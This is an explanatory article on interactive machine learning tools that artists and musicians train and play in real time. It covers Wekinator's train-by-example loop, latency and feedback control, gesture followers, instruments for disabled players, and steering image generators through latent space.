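# Interactive Machine Learning Tools for Creative Work and Continuous Human Control

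## What are interactive machine learning tools for creative work?

Interactive machine learning tools for creative work are computer systems that artists and musicians train, adjust or play while making a piece. For example, a person moves a hand in front of a camera, hears the sound change at once, and moves again in response. An ordinary AI generator instead has the person type a request, wait, and pick from the results.

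*Live Music Models* (Lyria Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the same difference in terms of timing. Offline, a user enters a request, waits L seconds and receives T seconds of audio. Live, T seconds of playing produce T seconds of unbroken sound, and each change the user makes takes effect after D seconds, a delay called the control latency. A long D interferes with the playing itself, whereas a long L only makes the user wait.

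In interactive machine learning, strictly speaking, a person repeatedly gives a model examples or feedback, retrains it, tries it and corrects it. Continuous control means a person can adjust a running system at any moment and perceive the effect quickly enough to respond. Someone who trains a gesture-controlled synthesizer and then performs on it does both, but steering a large music generator with sliders involves only continuous control, because performers don't retrain such models between musical phrases.

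Computers were improvising with live musicians well before text prompts were introduced. *Calliphony* (2026), which presents a musical instrument for the calligraphy brush, lists Rowe's interactive music systems, Lewis's *Voyager* and Pachet's *Continuator* among its predecessors. It notes that many recent generators rely on text or audio prompts and so suit offline work better than live performance. *The Ghost in the Keys* (2025), which presents a system for piano duets between a person and a model, attributes the apparently slow uptake of composing models among classically trained musicians to prompting and waiting, because these musicians depend on quick and often wordless feedback. The paper is tentative about whether uptake is slow, and other explanations, such as the quality of the music, would also fit.

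### Models, examples and mappings

A programmer can write rules that turn a hand position into a note. In machine learning, an algorithm instead builds a model from examples, a process called training. In the simplest case, each training example pairs an input with the output that should go with it. The trained model can then compute outputs for inputs that were not among the examples.

*The Machine Learning Algorithm as Creative Musical Tool* (Fiebrink and Caramiaux, 2016) gives the example of a musician using a video camera to record several examples of one hand position, labeled "A sharp", and several of another, labeled "F". The computer receives each position as a short list of numbers, such as the hand's coordinates in space. After training, the model labels new hand positions as one note or the other, which is classification. If the musician instead wants the pitch to slide from A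 sharp to F as the hand moves, the model has to output a continuous value, which is regression.

A mapping is the rule that turns a performer's sensed actions into settings for sound or image. Writing one by hand gives complete control over it, as Fiebrink and Caramiaux concede, but becomes impractical when the input is as large and noisy as video. A mapping often sends its results as MIDI, a standard format for digital messages between musical devices. According to DJ TechTools (2008), MIDI was originally meant to let one keyboard control other synthesizers. A MIDI message contains an instruction, such as which note to play or a knob's current position, rather than sound.

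A generative model produces new images, sound or text resembling its training data, whereas the model described so far only chooses settings for a synthesizer that somebody else built. Many generative models represent outputs in a latent space, where each point is a compact list of numbers that the model decodes into one output, so moving the point changes the picture or sound. Conditioning is information that the model receives to direct its output, such as text, a note or a sketch. For example, the Lyria Team's system converts text prompts into lists of numbers that a user can blend. A weighted sum of the lists for "techno" and "flute" comes close to the list for "techno flute", and the weights set how much each prompt counts.

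### The closed loop

Playing an instrument is a feedback process, which control theory defines precisely. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, describe a controller that senses what a system is doing, compares this with the desired behaviour, then computes and applies a correction. A thermostat does this with room temperature. The loop is closed when the output influences the next action, and open otherwise. A performer acts, perceives the result, compares it with what they want, and adjusts. Murray-Smith, in *Stratified, computational interaction via machine learning*, treats all computer use this way, reasoning that even the simplest command takes a bodily movement, often guided by feedback as it happens.

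After pressing "generate", a person can't adjust the output until the computation finishes, so the control loop is open. Rewording the prompt and trying again closes the loop, but each cycle takes seconds or minutes.

Delay does more harm than simply making everything late. A course chapter, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Control*, works through the case of a motor that must bring an arm to a desired angle d. At every step the controller moves the arm by a fraction β of the error it can see. Because the sensor reports the angle y one step late, the rule is

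y[n] = y[n − 1] + β(d − y[n − 2]).

With β at 1/4, the best value for this arrangement, the remaining error roughly halves at each step. If the sensor is one step slower, so that y[n − 3] replaces y[n − 2], and nothing else changes, the error shrinks only to about 0.77 of its size per step, and the arm starts to oscillate. When the arm starts at 0 and the target is 1, the first version approaches 1 without passing it. The second overshoots to 1.14 and has to come back, because it keeps correcting an error that is already gone. Lowering β would reduce the oscillation, but the controller would hardly respond.

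Delay also hurts people's performance considerably, even though they, unlike this controller, can anticipate. *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* reports an experiment in which people reached for targets under four lags. At 225 milliseconds, movements took 64 percent longer than with no lag, and error rates more than tripled. The model that best fitted the results multiplied the lag by the difficulty of the target, so the same delay harms fine movements more than coarse ones.

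Musicians tolerate even less delay. *Designing Neural Synthesizers for Low-Latency Interaction* (2025) adopts the target Wessel and Wright proposed for musical interaction of at most 10 milliseconds of latency, with variation, called jitter, of no more than 1 millisecond either way. It cites an experiment by Jack and colleagues in which performers using a percussive instrument accepted a steady 10-millisecond delay. A 20-millisecond delay spoiled the experience, and so did a 10-millisecond delay that varied by 3 milliseconds either way, even though the average was the same as in the acceptable case. Carney (2025), in *Qubit Instrumentation of Entanglement*, gives the usual explanation that players can sometimes compensate for a long delay, but only if it is consistent.

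Tolerable latency depends on the sound, so ten milliseconds is not a universal threshold. *Latency Tolerance for Gesture Controlled Continuous Sound* cites a study of musicians playing together over a network, who tolerated 100 milliseconds with a piano sound but only 20 with an accordion sound in the same piece. Longer delays seem acceptable for live images, even some that a drummer would find unplayable. In the doctoral thesis *Deep Visual Instruments*, the artist and researcher Akten (2021) reports latencies of 16 to 130 milliseconds across several visual systems and judges them more than sufficient.

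A fast response is of little use if the player can't make sense of it. To adjust a system, a person needs some expectation of what the adjustment will do, just as an engineered controller computes its corrections from a model of the system. Akten imagines an interface full of faders whose effect on the output nobody can understand, and points out that deep generative models come close to this in practice. The individual numbers in a latent space typically match no quality that a person could name. A performer with one fader per number might as well be changing the seed of a random number generator, even if the picture responds immediately. For Akten, it is enough that a person can learn to predict the system by playing with it, as people do with a violin.

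A closed loop can be tight or loose. Murray-Smith borrows a comparison with horse riding, in which the rider can hold the reins short or let them go slack, and argues for interfaces that let people move between the two. Someone giving full attention to a performance wants action and response closely coupled, while someone choosing background music may be happy to adjust the system now and then.

### Where a person can take hold

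A person can control a machine learning system by choosing its data, by shaping the model, or by steering the model while it runs.

The choice of data determines what the system can produce. Akten points to Helena Sarin, Sofia Crespo and Anna Ridler, artists who painstakingly select or create their own datasets and whose images viewers can recognise as theirs. Choosing the data shifts the whole range of possible outputs, but the model still determines each individual image. This form of control is also slow with deep neural networks, which may need millions of examples and weeks or months of training.

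Shaping the model means changing how it learns or how it is set up. In Akten's *Hello World*, an image model trains on a live camera feed while a performer adjusts the training settings, using the learning process itself to perform. Fiebrink and Caramiaux note that many such settings are notoriously hard to choose by intuition, and that musicians do better with the few that correspond to something they care about, such as how smoothly the output should change as the input does.

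Steering happens after training and does not change the model. In Akten's installation *Learning to See*, shown at the Barbican in London in 2019, visitors moved objects on a table under a camera, and a model turned the camera's picture into a new image in real time. Other models made for the same work render whatever is on the table as waves, fire or clouds. Each hand movement alters one particular image, which working on the dataset cannot do.

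These do not include picking the best from a batch of finished results, which is the main power a person has at a "generate" button. Akten regards such picking as discrimination rather than creation, but grants that curation can be artistic work. The two overlap, since a performer who sweeps through a latent space and stops at something good is also selecting. But the performer reached that result through their own movement and can move a little further from there.

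### From image classifiers to instruments

Interactive machine learning began with the discovery that, for some problems, a person could change the training examples and see the effect within seconds.

*A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) presented such a system, called Crayons. It was for interface designers who wanted a camera to pick out something such as a hand but knew nothing about image processing. In Fails and Olsen's experience, adjusting a manually built classifier for such a job could take weeks or months. With Crayons, the designer paints part of the hand in a sample image as "skin" and part of the surroundings as "background". The program trains a classifier on these labels and shows how it classifies every pixel by colouring the image. In the paper's example, the first classifier labels too much of the hand as background, so the designer paints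 more skin there. The second labels most of the hand correctly but also labels some of the background as skin, which the designer fixes with a little more painting. Fails and Olsen called this the "paint, view, correct" loop.

For the loop to work, training had to finish in one to three seconds on roughly 100,000 painted pixels with about 175 measurements each. Fails and Olsen rejected neural networks as far too slow to train, so they used decision trees, which sort examples by a series of simple tests and ignore measurements that do not help.

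Their companion paper, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), contrasted the approach with classical machine learning and is the usual citation for the term. Ware, Frank and colleagues had already used it in *Interactive machine learning* (2000) to describe letting users build classifiers.

In the classical procedure, someone collects a dataset and trains the model once, so it matters little if training takes days. The model must then perform well on data it has never seen, because nobody will be there to correct it. In Crayons, the user can respond to a wrong prediction by painting more examples. Fails and Olsen's aim was to "rapidly reflect that intent as expressed in concrete examples". A classical dataset should be representative of what the model will encounter, whereas users of an interactive tool add examples where the model has just gone wrong, so the dataset can be very small.

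Musicians had been using neural networks to map gestures to sound since the early 1990s. In 2009 Fiebrink and colleagues brought the quick loop to this work with Wekinator, a toolkit for building instruments by demonstration. The loop suits music because there is no correct answer to what a raised arm should sound like, whereas a hand tracker is either right or wrong about whether a pixel belongs to a hand. Fiebrink and Caramiaux observe that musicians often care about properties of a model that no automated test can measure adequately, so they have to judge those properties by playing it.

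Large generative models take longer than three seconds to retrain, so the 2003 approach does not carry over directly to the newest systems, and how a person can control them is partly an engineering question. Another question is who or what is acting. *Navigating relational agency in AI feedback musicianship* (2026) describes Agentier, an instrument whose model takes over within a tenth of a second when the player pauses, sending its own control messages between the player's gestures. One could call it an instrument, meaning an extension of the performer, or an agent, meaning another participant that makes some of the decisions. In either case, one can still ask whether the player's control is meaningful, a term Akten took from the debate on autonomous weapons. A player may move a fader and hear the result immediately, yet be unable to intend that result or take responsibility for it.

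## How do artists build a tool by giving it examples?

Wekinator, the toolkit that brought the quick training loop to music, lets a musician build an instrument by pairing a few gestures with sounds instead of coding the mapping between them. Fiebrink, Trueman and Cook (2009) presented the first version in *A Meta-Instrument for Interactive, On-the-Fly Machine Learning*. Fiebrink's later course text, *Interactive Machine Learning for Music*, reports more than 50,000 downloads.

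Lee, Freed and Wessel tried neural-network mappings in 1991, but training was slow and they released no software for other musicians. When Fiebrink started work in 2007, a laptop could train a small network in a few minutes or even seconds. But almost nobody was building instruments this way, and those who did tended to have doctorates in computer science or engineering.

### The Wekinator loop

One instrument in the course text uses a GameTrak, a controller for a golf video game that senses the position of two strings as the player pulls them. The GameTrak controls nine settings of Blotar, a software simulation of a physical instrument.

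The controller sends Wekinator a stream of numbers describing where the strings are. To make a training example, the player chooses values they like for the nine sound settings, holds the strings in the position that should produce that sound, and records the sensor readings together with the settings. Wekinator can also play a prepared sequence of sounds while the player moves along to it, which yields many examples in one pass.

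After giving a handful of examples, the player starts the training, which often takes a few seconds or less. Wekinator builds nine models, one for each sound setting, and by default each model uses all the sensor readings. The easiest instrument to build with hand-written code works like a mixing desk, where each sensor controls only one setting. Fiebrink's *Machine learning as meta-instrument* cites experiments by Hunt and Kirk in which people found it more engaging when each sensor could affect several settings, and also controlled complex tasks better that way.

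The player can now move the strings anywhere and hear the result. If one position gives the wrong sound, they record that position again with the right sound and retrain the model. If they find a good sound by accident, they can keep it by recording it as a new example. They can also delete examples that no longer suit the piece. In *Nets0*, one of the first pieces for Wekinator, the performers do all of this on stage.

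A composer can change the training examples until the model works as intended, because the examples are evidence only of what the composer wants. *Real-time Human Interaction with Supervised Learning Algorithms for Music Composition and Performance* (Fiebrink, 2011) describes the training set as merely the "interface" through which users communicate their goals. In most of machine learning, changing the data this way would be malpractice. A medical researcher who edited patient records to make a model more accurate would ruin the study, because the records are evidence about the world.

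Wekinator offers classification algorithms, which suit an instrument that switches between drum patterns, and regression algorithms, which are needed for an instrument that bends a pitch. The classifiers include nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the most similar recorded examples, and decision trees, the method Crayons uses. They also include support vector machines, which place the boundary between two categories as far as possible from the examples on both sides, and AdaBoost, which combines many crude classifiers into a better one. For regression, Wekinator offers neural networks as well as linear and polynomial regression, which fit straight lines and simple curves.

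### Three hand heights

The choice of algorithm matters even in a very small case. Suppose a camera reports the height of a hand as a number between 0 and 1, and a musician demonstrates three pitches: 200 Hz at height 0.1, 400 Hz at 0.5 and 1000 Hz at 0.9. Linear regression finds the straight line for which the squared errors on the examples add up to the smallest total. Its slope is

a = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

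where x is height, y is pitch, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, here 0.5 and 533. The top sum comes to 320 and the bottom one to 0.32, so the slope is 1000. Since the line always passes through the average point, pitch = 1000 × height + 33.

At height 0.5 the musician therefore hears 533 Hz instead of 400 Hz. The natural correction is to demonstrate the middle position again. This lowers the average pitch of the examples to 500 Hz but doesn't change the slope, because the new example is at the average height. The whole line moves down by 33 Hz, so the middle gets closer to the pitch the musician demonstrated, but both ends, which were already too low, get further from theirs.

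| Hand height | Demonstrated | Line | Line, middle example twice | Curve | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 133 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 533 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.6 | none | 633 | 600 | 513 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 1000 | 933 | 900 | 1000 | 1000 |

Repeating the demonstration more often doesn't help. With ten copies of the middle example, the line gives 433 Hz in the middle but only 33 Hz at the bottom, which is barely audible. No straight line can reproduce all three examples, because they don't lie on one.

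Nearest neighbour, set to use the single closest example, reproduces all three examples exactly. But it can play only their three pitches, and it jumps an octave, from 200 to 400 Hz, as the hand passes height 0.3. If the hand rests at that height and the camera reading wavers by 0.01, the pitch flickers between the two notes. With the straight line, the same wavering moves the pitch by 10 Hz either way.

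A quadratic curve, which polynomial regression can fit, reproduces all three examples and still changes smoothly. But its lowest point is at height 0.1, so lowering the hand further makes the pitch rise again. The pitch also changes unevenly, rising about 13 Hz between heights 0.1 and 0.2 but about 188 Hz between 0.8 and 0.9. Katan (2016), in *Using Interactive Machine Learning to Sonify Visually Impaired Dancers’ Movement*, met this difficulty in practice and identified a need to ensure even rates of change in regression models. Such a curve could easily mislead a dancer who relies on sound to judge the size of a movement.

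No example covers height 0.6, where the algorithms' outputs range from 400 to 633 Hz. The choice of algorithm therefore determines much of how the instrument behaves between examples.

The choice of units also matters. People hear pitch in ratios, and if the musician records the same three pitches in semitones instead of hertz, they lie almost on a straight line. Linear regression then misses the middle note by 1.3 semitones instead of 5, even though the gestures and sounds are the same. A musician who only adds and deletes examples would never find this improvement.

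Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011), in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, conclude that accuracy on the training set may matter more than usual in an interactive tool, because each example may be a deliberate instruction. Designers of learning algorithms commonly accept some errors on the training examples to get better results on new data.

### How musicians judged their models

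The same paper reports three studies of people using Wekinator. In the first, seven composers at Princeton (six doctoral students and one faculty member) met for three hours a week over ten weeks. They used the program in their own work and proposed changes, which the developers made between meetings. In the second, 21 undergraduates each built a classifier that triggered sounds and a neural-network instrument that they could control continuously. The third followed a professional cellist and composer as she trained the K-Bow, a cello bow with sensors for acceleration, tilt, position, hair tension and grip. She wanted eight classifiers to label things such as bow direction, speed and articulation, so that her own composition software could respond to the labels.

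Participants could test a model by playing it or by cross-validation, in which the computer repeatedly holds out a different part of the training set, trains on the rest, and checks its predictions on the held-out part. The composers never used cross-validation. On average, the students ran it once per task and played the model about five times. The cellist also preferred playing, although the study required her to play and rate every new version.

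The composers were mostly not after accuracy, and the percentage of correct predictions does not measure what mattered to them. They would pick a few interesting sounds, attach each to a gesture, and then explore what the model produced between and beyond them. They valued complicated behaviour and unexpected sounds. But when they had demonstrated a sound because they meant to use it, they were unhappy if the model didn't reproduce it. Mistakes did not matter on gestures that nobody would use in the performance, and several users practised the gestures that worked, much as they would practise on an ordinary instrument.

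The cellist's case is a harder test because accuracy was extremely important to her. She rated each version of each classifier from 1 to 10, and Fiebrink and colleagues later compared her ratings with the cross-validation results. For speed and articulation, the versions she rated higher also tended to do better in cross-validation, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.93. For horizontal position, vertical position, bow direction and whether the bow was on the string, the versions she rated higher tended to do worse, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.74.

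The problem was in the training sets. In one early set for horizontal position, every example of one category had the wrong label. The examples were easy to tell apart, so a model could learn the wrong labels perfectly and still pass a test that used them. In the other three tasks, she had probably varied something else along with the feature she meant to teach, such as which string she was playing. A model can then learn to recognise the string instead, and cross-validation will not reveal this because the held-out examples have the same flaw. She discovered the problem by playing the model, and went on to build classifiers that she rated 10 for all four tasks.

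The coefficients are weak evidence because they come from one musician, and the paper includes any task with at least three versions, so some may be based on very few data points. The explanation is more convincing, because it would apply to anyone who records their own training set and has not yet noticed its flaws.

Even a correct classifier could be annoying to use. The cellist wanted the label to change once, cleanly, as she drew the bow from the frog (the end she holds) towards the middle, and cared less about exactly where it changed. Some classifiers switched back and forth between labels before settling. She also objected when a model gave the right label but rated several wrong ones as fairly probable, once exclaiming, "Come on, be more sure than that!"

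### Following a gesture through time

A model that uses only the hand's current position gives the same pitch at height 0.5 whether the hand is rising or falling. This is fine for many instruments, but a conductor's beat or a drawn circle has a beginning, a middle and an end, and the same position can mean different things at different stages.

Many gesture recognisers identify a movement only after it ends, which is too late for someone who wants to shape a sound while moving. Bevilacqua, Zamborlin and colleagues built a system that produces output continuously during the gesture, which they describe in *Continuous realtime gesture following and recognition*.

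Gesture followers of this type commonly use a hidden Markov model, which treats a recorded gesture as a chain of stages. Each stage has typical sensor readings, and a performer can linger in a stage or move on to a later one. Whenever a new reading arrives, the program updates the probability of each stage based on how well the reading fits it and where the performer probably was a moment before. For example, if a hand at height 0.5 has just come down from the top, the performer is most likely in the falling half of the gesture. The program thus keeps a running estimate of how far the performer is through the gesture. Fiebrink and Caramiaux mention using such an estimate to control the playback position in a sound sample, so that the sound speeds up and slows down with the movement.

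In 2014 Françoise, Schnell and colleagues published a set of tools for "mapping by demonstration" in *Probabilistic Models for Designing Motion and Sound Relationships*. Some of their models learn only the movement, and the user attaches sounds afterwards. Others learn movement and sound together from paired recordings. In one prototype, the user moves a handheld motion sensor while making vocal noises, and the model learns how the two unfold together. When the user later repeats the movement, the program reassembles the matching vocal sound from tiny fragments of recordings. A simpler prototype uses a contact microphone to distinguish rubbing, scratching and tapping on a surface. It needs no memory of earlier sound because the texture of the sound at any instant is enough to tell them apart.

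Giving the program memory places extra demands on the artist. For a prototype that mixes recorded sounds according to the player's gestures, Françoise and colleagues recorded each gesture several times, varying its speed and breadth so that the program would still recognise it when performed differently. Such a system also requires gestures whose course is known in advance, so it suits choreographed pieces better than free improvisation. The paper demonstrates prototypes but does not test them with other musicians.

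The way a system represents time affects which gestures it can follow, as a recent project with a drummer shows. In *Rescuing Performance from the Demo*, Shier, Pelinski and colleagues (2026) describe four months of work with the London percussionist Jem Doulton on a drum kit that also controls synthesizers. Like most such tools, theirs initially relied on an onset detector, which registers when something strikes a drum. A small neural network then classified the stroke, for example as a hit on the head or on the rim. Doulton picked up a wire brush and asked how it would sound. The result bore little relation to the gesture, because sweeping a brush across a drum is one continuous movement and the detector could represent only separate strikes.

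More brush examples would not have fixed this, because the information was lost before any learning began. The researcher first tried to isolate the brush sound by decomposing its spectrum, but this could not reliably exclude ordinary hits. He then trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one moment to the next, on session recordings that the team had labelled by hand. The network detects sustained gestures and also produces a continuous signal that can adjust a synthesizer's controls. A second network of the same design distinguishes buzz rolls from regular double strokes. Doulton recorded a ten-track album with the finished kit.

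This loop was much slower than Wekinator's. The sessions were about two weeks apart, and a specialist did the programming in between. The examples came from the musician's own playing, but the musician could not have taught the system about brushes without help.

Shier and colleagues use the term "technological capture" for musical practice coming to serve the technology. Doulton had experienced something similar in a band where electronic pads gradually replaced his acoustic drums, until he felt a backing track could have replaced him. The new network did not entirely remove this risk, because it still sorts playing into discrete and continuous gestures, a boundary they call an artefact of the system.

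### Instruments for disabled players

Training by example looks particularly promising for people who cannot play standard instruments, because the examples can come from whatever movements a person can make. Katan, Grierson and Fiebrink (2015), in *Using Interactive Machine Learning to Support Interface Development*, tried this in six workshops with Heart n Soul, an arts centre that works mainly with adults with cognitive, physical and sensory impairments. The team built twelve instruments with Wekinator and expected to retrain them on the spot for each participant.

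Participants' attempts to build an instrument from example gestures mostly failed. They often had trouble choosing gestures that a classifier could tell apart, remembering which ones they had chosen, and repeating them consistently. They also found it hard to understand how the training produced the instrument.

Instruments that the team had trained beforehand worked better, especially those with continuous control. People moved around to find out what sounds were available and gradually settled on a few positions or movements that they found easy and that sounded different. They ended up with a personal set of gestures without training a model. With instruments that recognised separate gestures, people usually got frustrated if there were more than about five. One popular design used only a person's position in the room to select one of four drum samples, which left them free to dance.

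In these workshops the players adapted to a fixed model, although the team had planned for the model to adapt to the players. Continuous control helped the players more than being able to retrain the model. The evidence comes from observations and conversations, not measurements of performance, but the failure of on-the-spot training is more credible because the team had expected it to work.

*Sound Control* (Parke-Wolfe, Scurto and Fiebrink, 2019) describes a program of the same name that lets music therapists and teachers train instruments for the disabled children they work with. The adult chooses an input, such as a webcam that tracks a coloured toy, and a way of making sound, such as a set of loops. In "precise" mode, the adult then records examples much as in Wekinator. In "quick" mode, the adult holds a button while the child moves, and the program picks several of the child's positions,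 pairs each with random sound settings, and trains on those pairs. Within moments the child has an instrument that covers their own range of movement, and the adult can refine it later with precise examples.

Two practitioners used the program in their work for nearly a year. One of them regularly retrained it mid-session. She watched the child rather than the screen and pressed the space bar when the child made a movement she wanted to use. If a child seemed to be reaching for a new sound, she could put one there. She also hid a dog's bark within a child's reach and challenged the child to find it. Both practitioners wanted children to notice that their movements were making a difference, to move more, and to listen. Neither was usually trying to build a polished instrument for performance.

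Retraining during a session had been cumbersome in the 2015 workshops. It was practical here because the program retrained automatically after each new example and an experienced adult decided what to record. The child controls the sound, but the adult decides which movements the program responds to and what effects they can have. The published account is based on interviews with the two practitioners, who had helped to shape the software, so the children's experiences are described only through them.

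### Are examples better than code?

The strongest argument for building tools from examples is that examples convey bodily knowledge better than code does. A violin teacher shows a student how to move the bow arm instead of writing down a function, and Fiebrink argues that training examples let people communicate with a computer in the same way. The composer Michelle Nagai used Wekinator to build the MARtLET, a wearable piece of tree bark with 28 light sensors that control up to 15 sound settings. She said the experience was like composing for cello by sitting down with one and trying things out. The composer Dan Trueman found it very difficult to make an instrument feel right with explicit rules once it had more than two or three inputs or outputs.

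They are surely right on the practical point. Few people could write a satisfying function that turns 28 noisy light readings into 15 sound settings, and fewer would rewrite it several times in an afternoon. Fiebrink reports that several composers who had built instruments in code kept ones they disliked because changing them took so much effort.

It is less certain that the resulting instruments express more of a musician's bodily knowledge. The seven Princeton composers gave Wekinator 4.5 out of 5 for letting them create more expressive models than other techniques did, but they had spent ten weeks helping to design it. Trueman co-wrote the papers that presented and evaluated the program, and Fiebrink thanks him in her thesis as a collaborator and test subject. Testing this would require having the same person build the same instrument once from examples and once in code, which none of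 the three studies did.

The cellist's bodily knowledge was slightly wrong, because her examples recorded arm movements that were not quite what she believed she was making. Her articulation classifier kept confusing spiccato and ricochet, two strokes in which the bow bounces. She examined her playing and concluded that her spiccato really was too much like ricochet. After she corrected it, both the classifier and her cello sound improved. She had the skill to notice the difference, but a less experienced player would have built a bad habit into the instrument.

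Fiebrink says that fewer than ten examples can be enough for a simple mapping, and dozens or perhaps hundreds for others. But a small set recorded by one person in one room may fail if the lighting changes, the camera moves, or someone recalibrates the sensors. Adding examples from the new conditions may fix this. A gesture recogniser that must work for many different bodies needs data from many people, and for that she recommends conventional machine learning. She also advises against the interactive approach when the relationship between input and output is too complicated for a fast algorithm to learn from little data, as with raw audio.

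Faults are also hard to trace. A programmer who gets 533 Hz instead of 400 can read the rule that produced it, but someone with nine neural networks can mostly just play, listen, and guess which examples to change. Wekinator offered no guidance on this, and when a model failed badly, users sometimes deleted the whole training set and began again. Still, ten of the 21 students said they had learned to give clearer examples, for instance by tilting a motion sensor all the way instead of halfway. Twelve changed their minds about which gestures to use, either because the first ones had failed or because the model did something useful with a new one, so their finished instruments partly reflected what the algorithm could learn easily.

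Examples and code work well together, and the cellist used both. She and the researchers built a display of the probability the model assigned to each label. It showed her that the three articulations the model misclassified each still produced a distinctive pattern of probabilities, so a few lines of code could turn each pattern into the right label. Code is also better for enforcing strict limits, such as a maximum safe volume, because examples can't guarantee how a model will respond to a gesture that nobody recorded.

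More recent tools also let artists train models by example. FluCoMa adds machine learning to several music programming environments, Google's Teachable Machine trains simple image, sound and pose classifiers in a web browser, and InteractML works similarly inside game engines. Wekinator has also stayed in use, and Laetitia Sonami has performed with an instrument built with it since 2012. A model trained by example can control other neural networks as well as conventional synthesizers. The musician Gabriel Vigliensoni has used Wekinator and FluCoMa to map gestures to the latent space of RAVE, a neural network that generates audio. This lets a small model trained on a few demonstrations control a much larger one that the performer does not have to retrain.

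## How can a person steer a neural network's images or sounds as they are made?

The player of the GameTrak instrument controls nine sound settings that the designers of Blotar chose and named. A large generative network has no such settings. Its developers train it once, on thousands or millions of examples, and the layout of its latent space is a by-product of the training. A musician who maps gestures to RAVE's latent space can move around in it but has to discover what each part sounds like.

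The image networks that Akten works with typically use latent vectors, which are lists of 128 to 512 numbers. A colour picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 3,145,728 numbers, three per pixel, so a list of 512 is 6,144 times shorter. A network can compress pictures this much only by using what they have in common. Ordinary training doesn't make it store smiling, age and lighting in separate numbers, so increasing one number may change all three a little.

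Between about 2015 and 2018 Akten built five systems, each of which gives a person something more useful to move.

| System | What the person moves | What changes | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sketching | A drawing program's "pen", or lines on the same canvas | The program's next strokes | 2–5 frames per second |
| Text steered by gesture | Sliders, a finger or a hand in the air | The mix of writing styles | 10–20 characters per second |
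| *Hello World* | Faders, and anything in front of a camera | How the network learns, and from what | 10–60 frames per second |
| *Learning to See* | Objects or drawings under a camera, and sliders | The layout and texture of the picture | 15–60 frames per second |
| *Deep Meditations* | Clips in a video editor | A path through latent space | Not live |

The thesis gives a minimum of 15 frames per second for the live systems in general, on high-end consumer hardware. Its latency range of 16 to 130 milliseconds appears to come from the frame rates, since the systems usually respond within one or two frames. One frame lasts about 17 milliseconds at 60 frames per second, and two last about 133 milliseconds at 15 frames per second. If so, the range doesn't include any delay from the camera or projector. The sketching program ran far below the 15-frame minimum, and *Hello World* could fall below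 it on a laptop.

Akten ran no user studies and judged the five systems by making art with them. Of these, the text system, *Hello World* and *Learning to See* qualified as instruments.

### Moving through latent space

An image generator of the simplest kind is a function G that turns a latent vector z into a picture y:

y = G(z)

During training, each number in z comes at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Anyone can later get a random picture by drawing a new list in the same way. To travel from one picture to another, a program mixes their vectors:

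z(t) = (1 − t)z₁ + t z₂

A fader that moves t from 0 to 1 gradually turns the first picture into the second. If the two pictures show the same face looking left and looking right, the head turns. Each picture along the way is a complete output of the network, not an overlay of two faces as in a cross-fade. If the two pictures show a tree and a chair, the ones in between are hard to predict.

The straight line between two points has a geometric flaw. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and with 512 random numbers it almost always comes out within about 2 of 22.6. The points used in training therefore lie in a thin shell, like the skin of a soap bubble. Two random vectors are also nearly at right angles, so the point halfway between them has a length of only about 16. That is deep inside the bubble, where the network has had practically no training and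 the pictures tend to be poor. Spherical interpolation follows the surface instead:

z(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] z₁ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] z₂

Here θ is the angle between the vectors. If θ is 90°, the halfway point is 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂ instead of 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, and its length is again 22.6.

Interpolation needs two pictures that the performer already likes. A slider with a name, such as "glasses", needs a direction. In an example from 2015 that Akten recounts, Radford and colleagues took the latent vectors of several faces with glasses and several without, and subtracted one average from the other:

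d = average z with glasses − average z without

Adding d to the vector z of a new face puts glasses on it, and a slider s can control the strength of the effect by changing the sum to z + s·d. Averaging helps because most of the other differences between the faces cancel out, but anything that tends to accompany glasses remains. If the people with glasses in the sample are mostly older, moving the slider will also age the face. The cellist who trained Wekinator had the same problem when she changed strings along with the bow movement she meant to teach.

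To apply such a slider to an existing photograph, a program must first find a latent vector that produces a similar image. Some networks include an encoder, a part that computes the vector directly. For others, the program has to search for the vector by adjusting it repeatedly, which is easier to do before a show than during one.

*Deep Meditations* uses latent space to plan films. Akten trained a network on more than 100,000 Flickr photographs with tags such as "bacteria", "nebula" and "worship". The network generated too many flowers and too few bacteria, so the first step was to edit a video of random outputs by deleting some frames and duplicating others. Each frame kept a link to its latent vector. When the artist cut the video in ordinary editing software, a script made the same cuts in the list of vectors, and another program filled in the path between the remaining vectors.

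The path can still pass through images the artist didn't expect. A route from a mountain to a flower might pass through buildings, in which case the artist has to add a picture in between to force a detour. Joining the chosen pictures by spherical interpolation also makes the motion jerk at each one, because the direction changes suddenly. Slowing down before each picture removes the jerk but stops the film every time. Akten mostly smoothed the path with a moving average and projected the result back onto the sphere. The film then keeps the intended timing but shows only a close variant of each picture. Another method uses springs to pull a simulated particle from picture to picture. The particle reaches every picture, but the artist can't easily set when.

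*Autolume-Live* (Kraasch, 2023) lets VJs, who perform visuals live, usually to music, use latent space on stage. The program runs StyleGAN2, an image generator that produces each picture in a single pass, at 30 frames per second for pictures 1024 pixels wide and 50 for pictures 512 pixels wide. Compressing the network raises these rates to 40 and 60. Diffusion models, which many prompt-based tools use, need more computation per picture because they start from noise and remove it in repeated steps.

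In *Autolume-Live*, the music can control the picture, for instance through its loudness, while the VJ changes other settings by hand. To find useful directions, the program uses GANSpace, which looks for those along which a network's internal values vary most. The user doesn't have to collect faces with and without glasses, but does have to watch what each direction does and decide whether it is useful enough to assign to a fader. Network bending, another technique, alters values in the middle of the network and can, for example, enlarge the eyes in a generated face. The first version limited performers to incoming sound and a fixed set of controller functions. After two installations, Kraasch opened the settings to any software that sends Open Sound Control, a common message format in live performance.

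Kraasch says latency must be under 50 milliseconds for a VJ to accept it and equates this with at least 20 frames per second, but latency and frame rate are different quantities. A system that takes 200 milliseconds to make each picture can still deliver 20 per second if it works on four at once, but it will respond 150 milliseconds too late. The reported frame rates show that the motion can look smooth, while the delay a performer would feel depends on the whole chain from controller to screen. The two installations used pictures generated in advance, so the evidence for live use comes mainly from rehearsals and demonstration set-ups.

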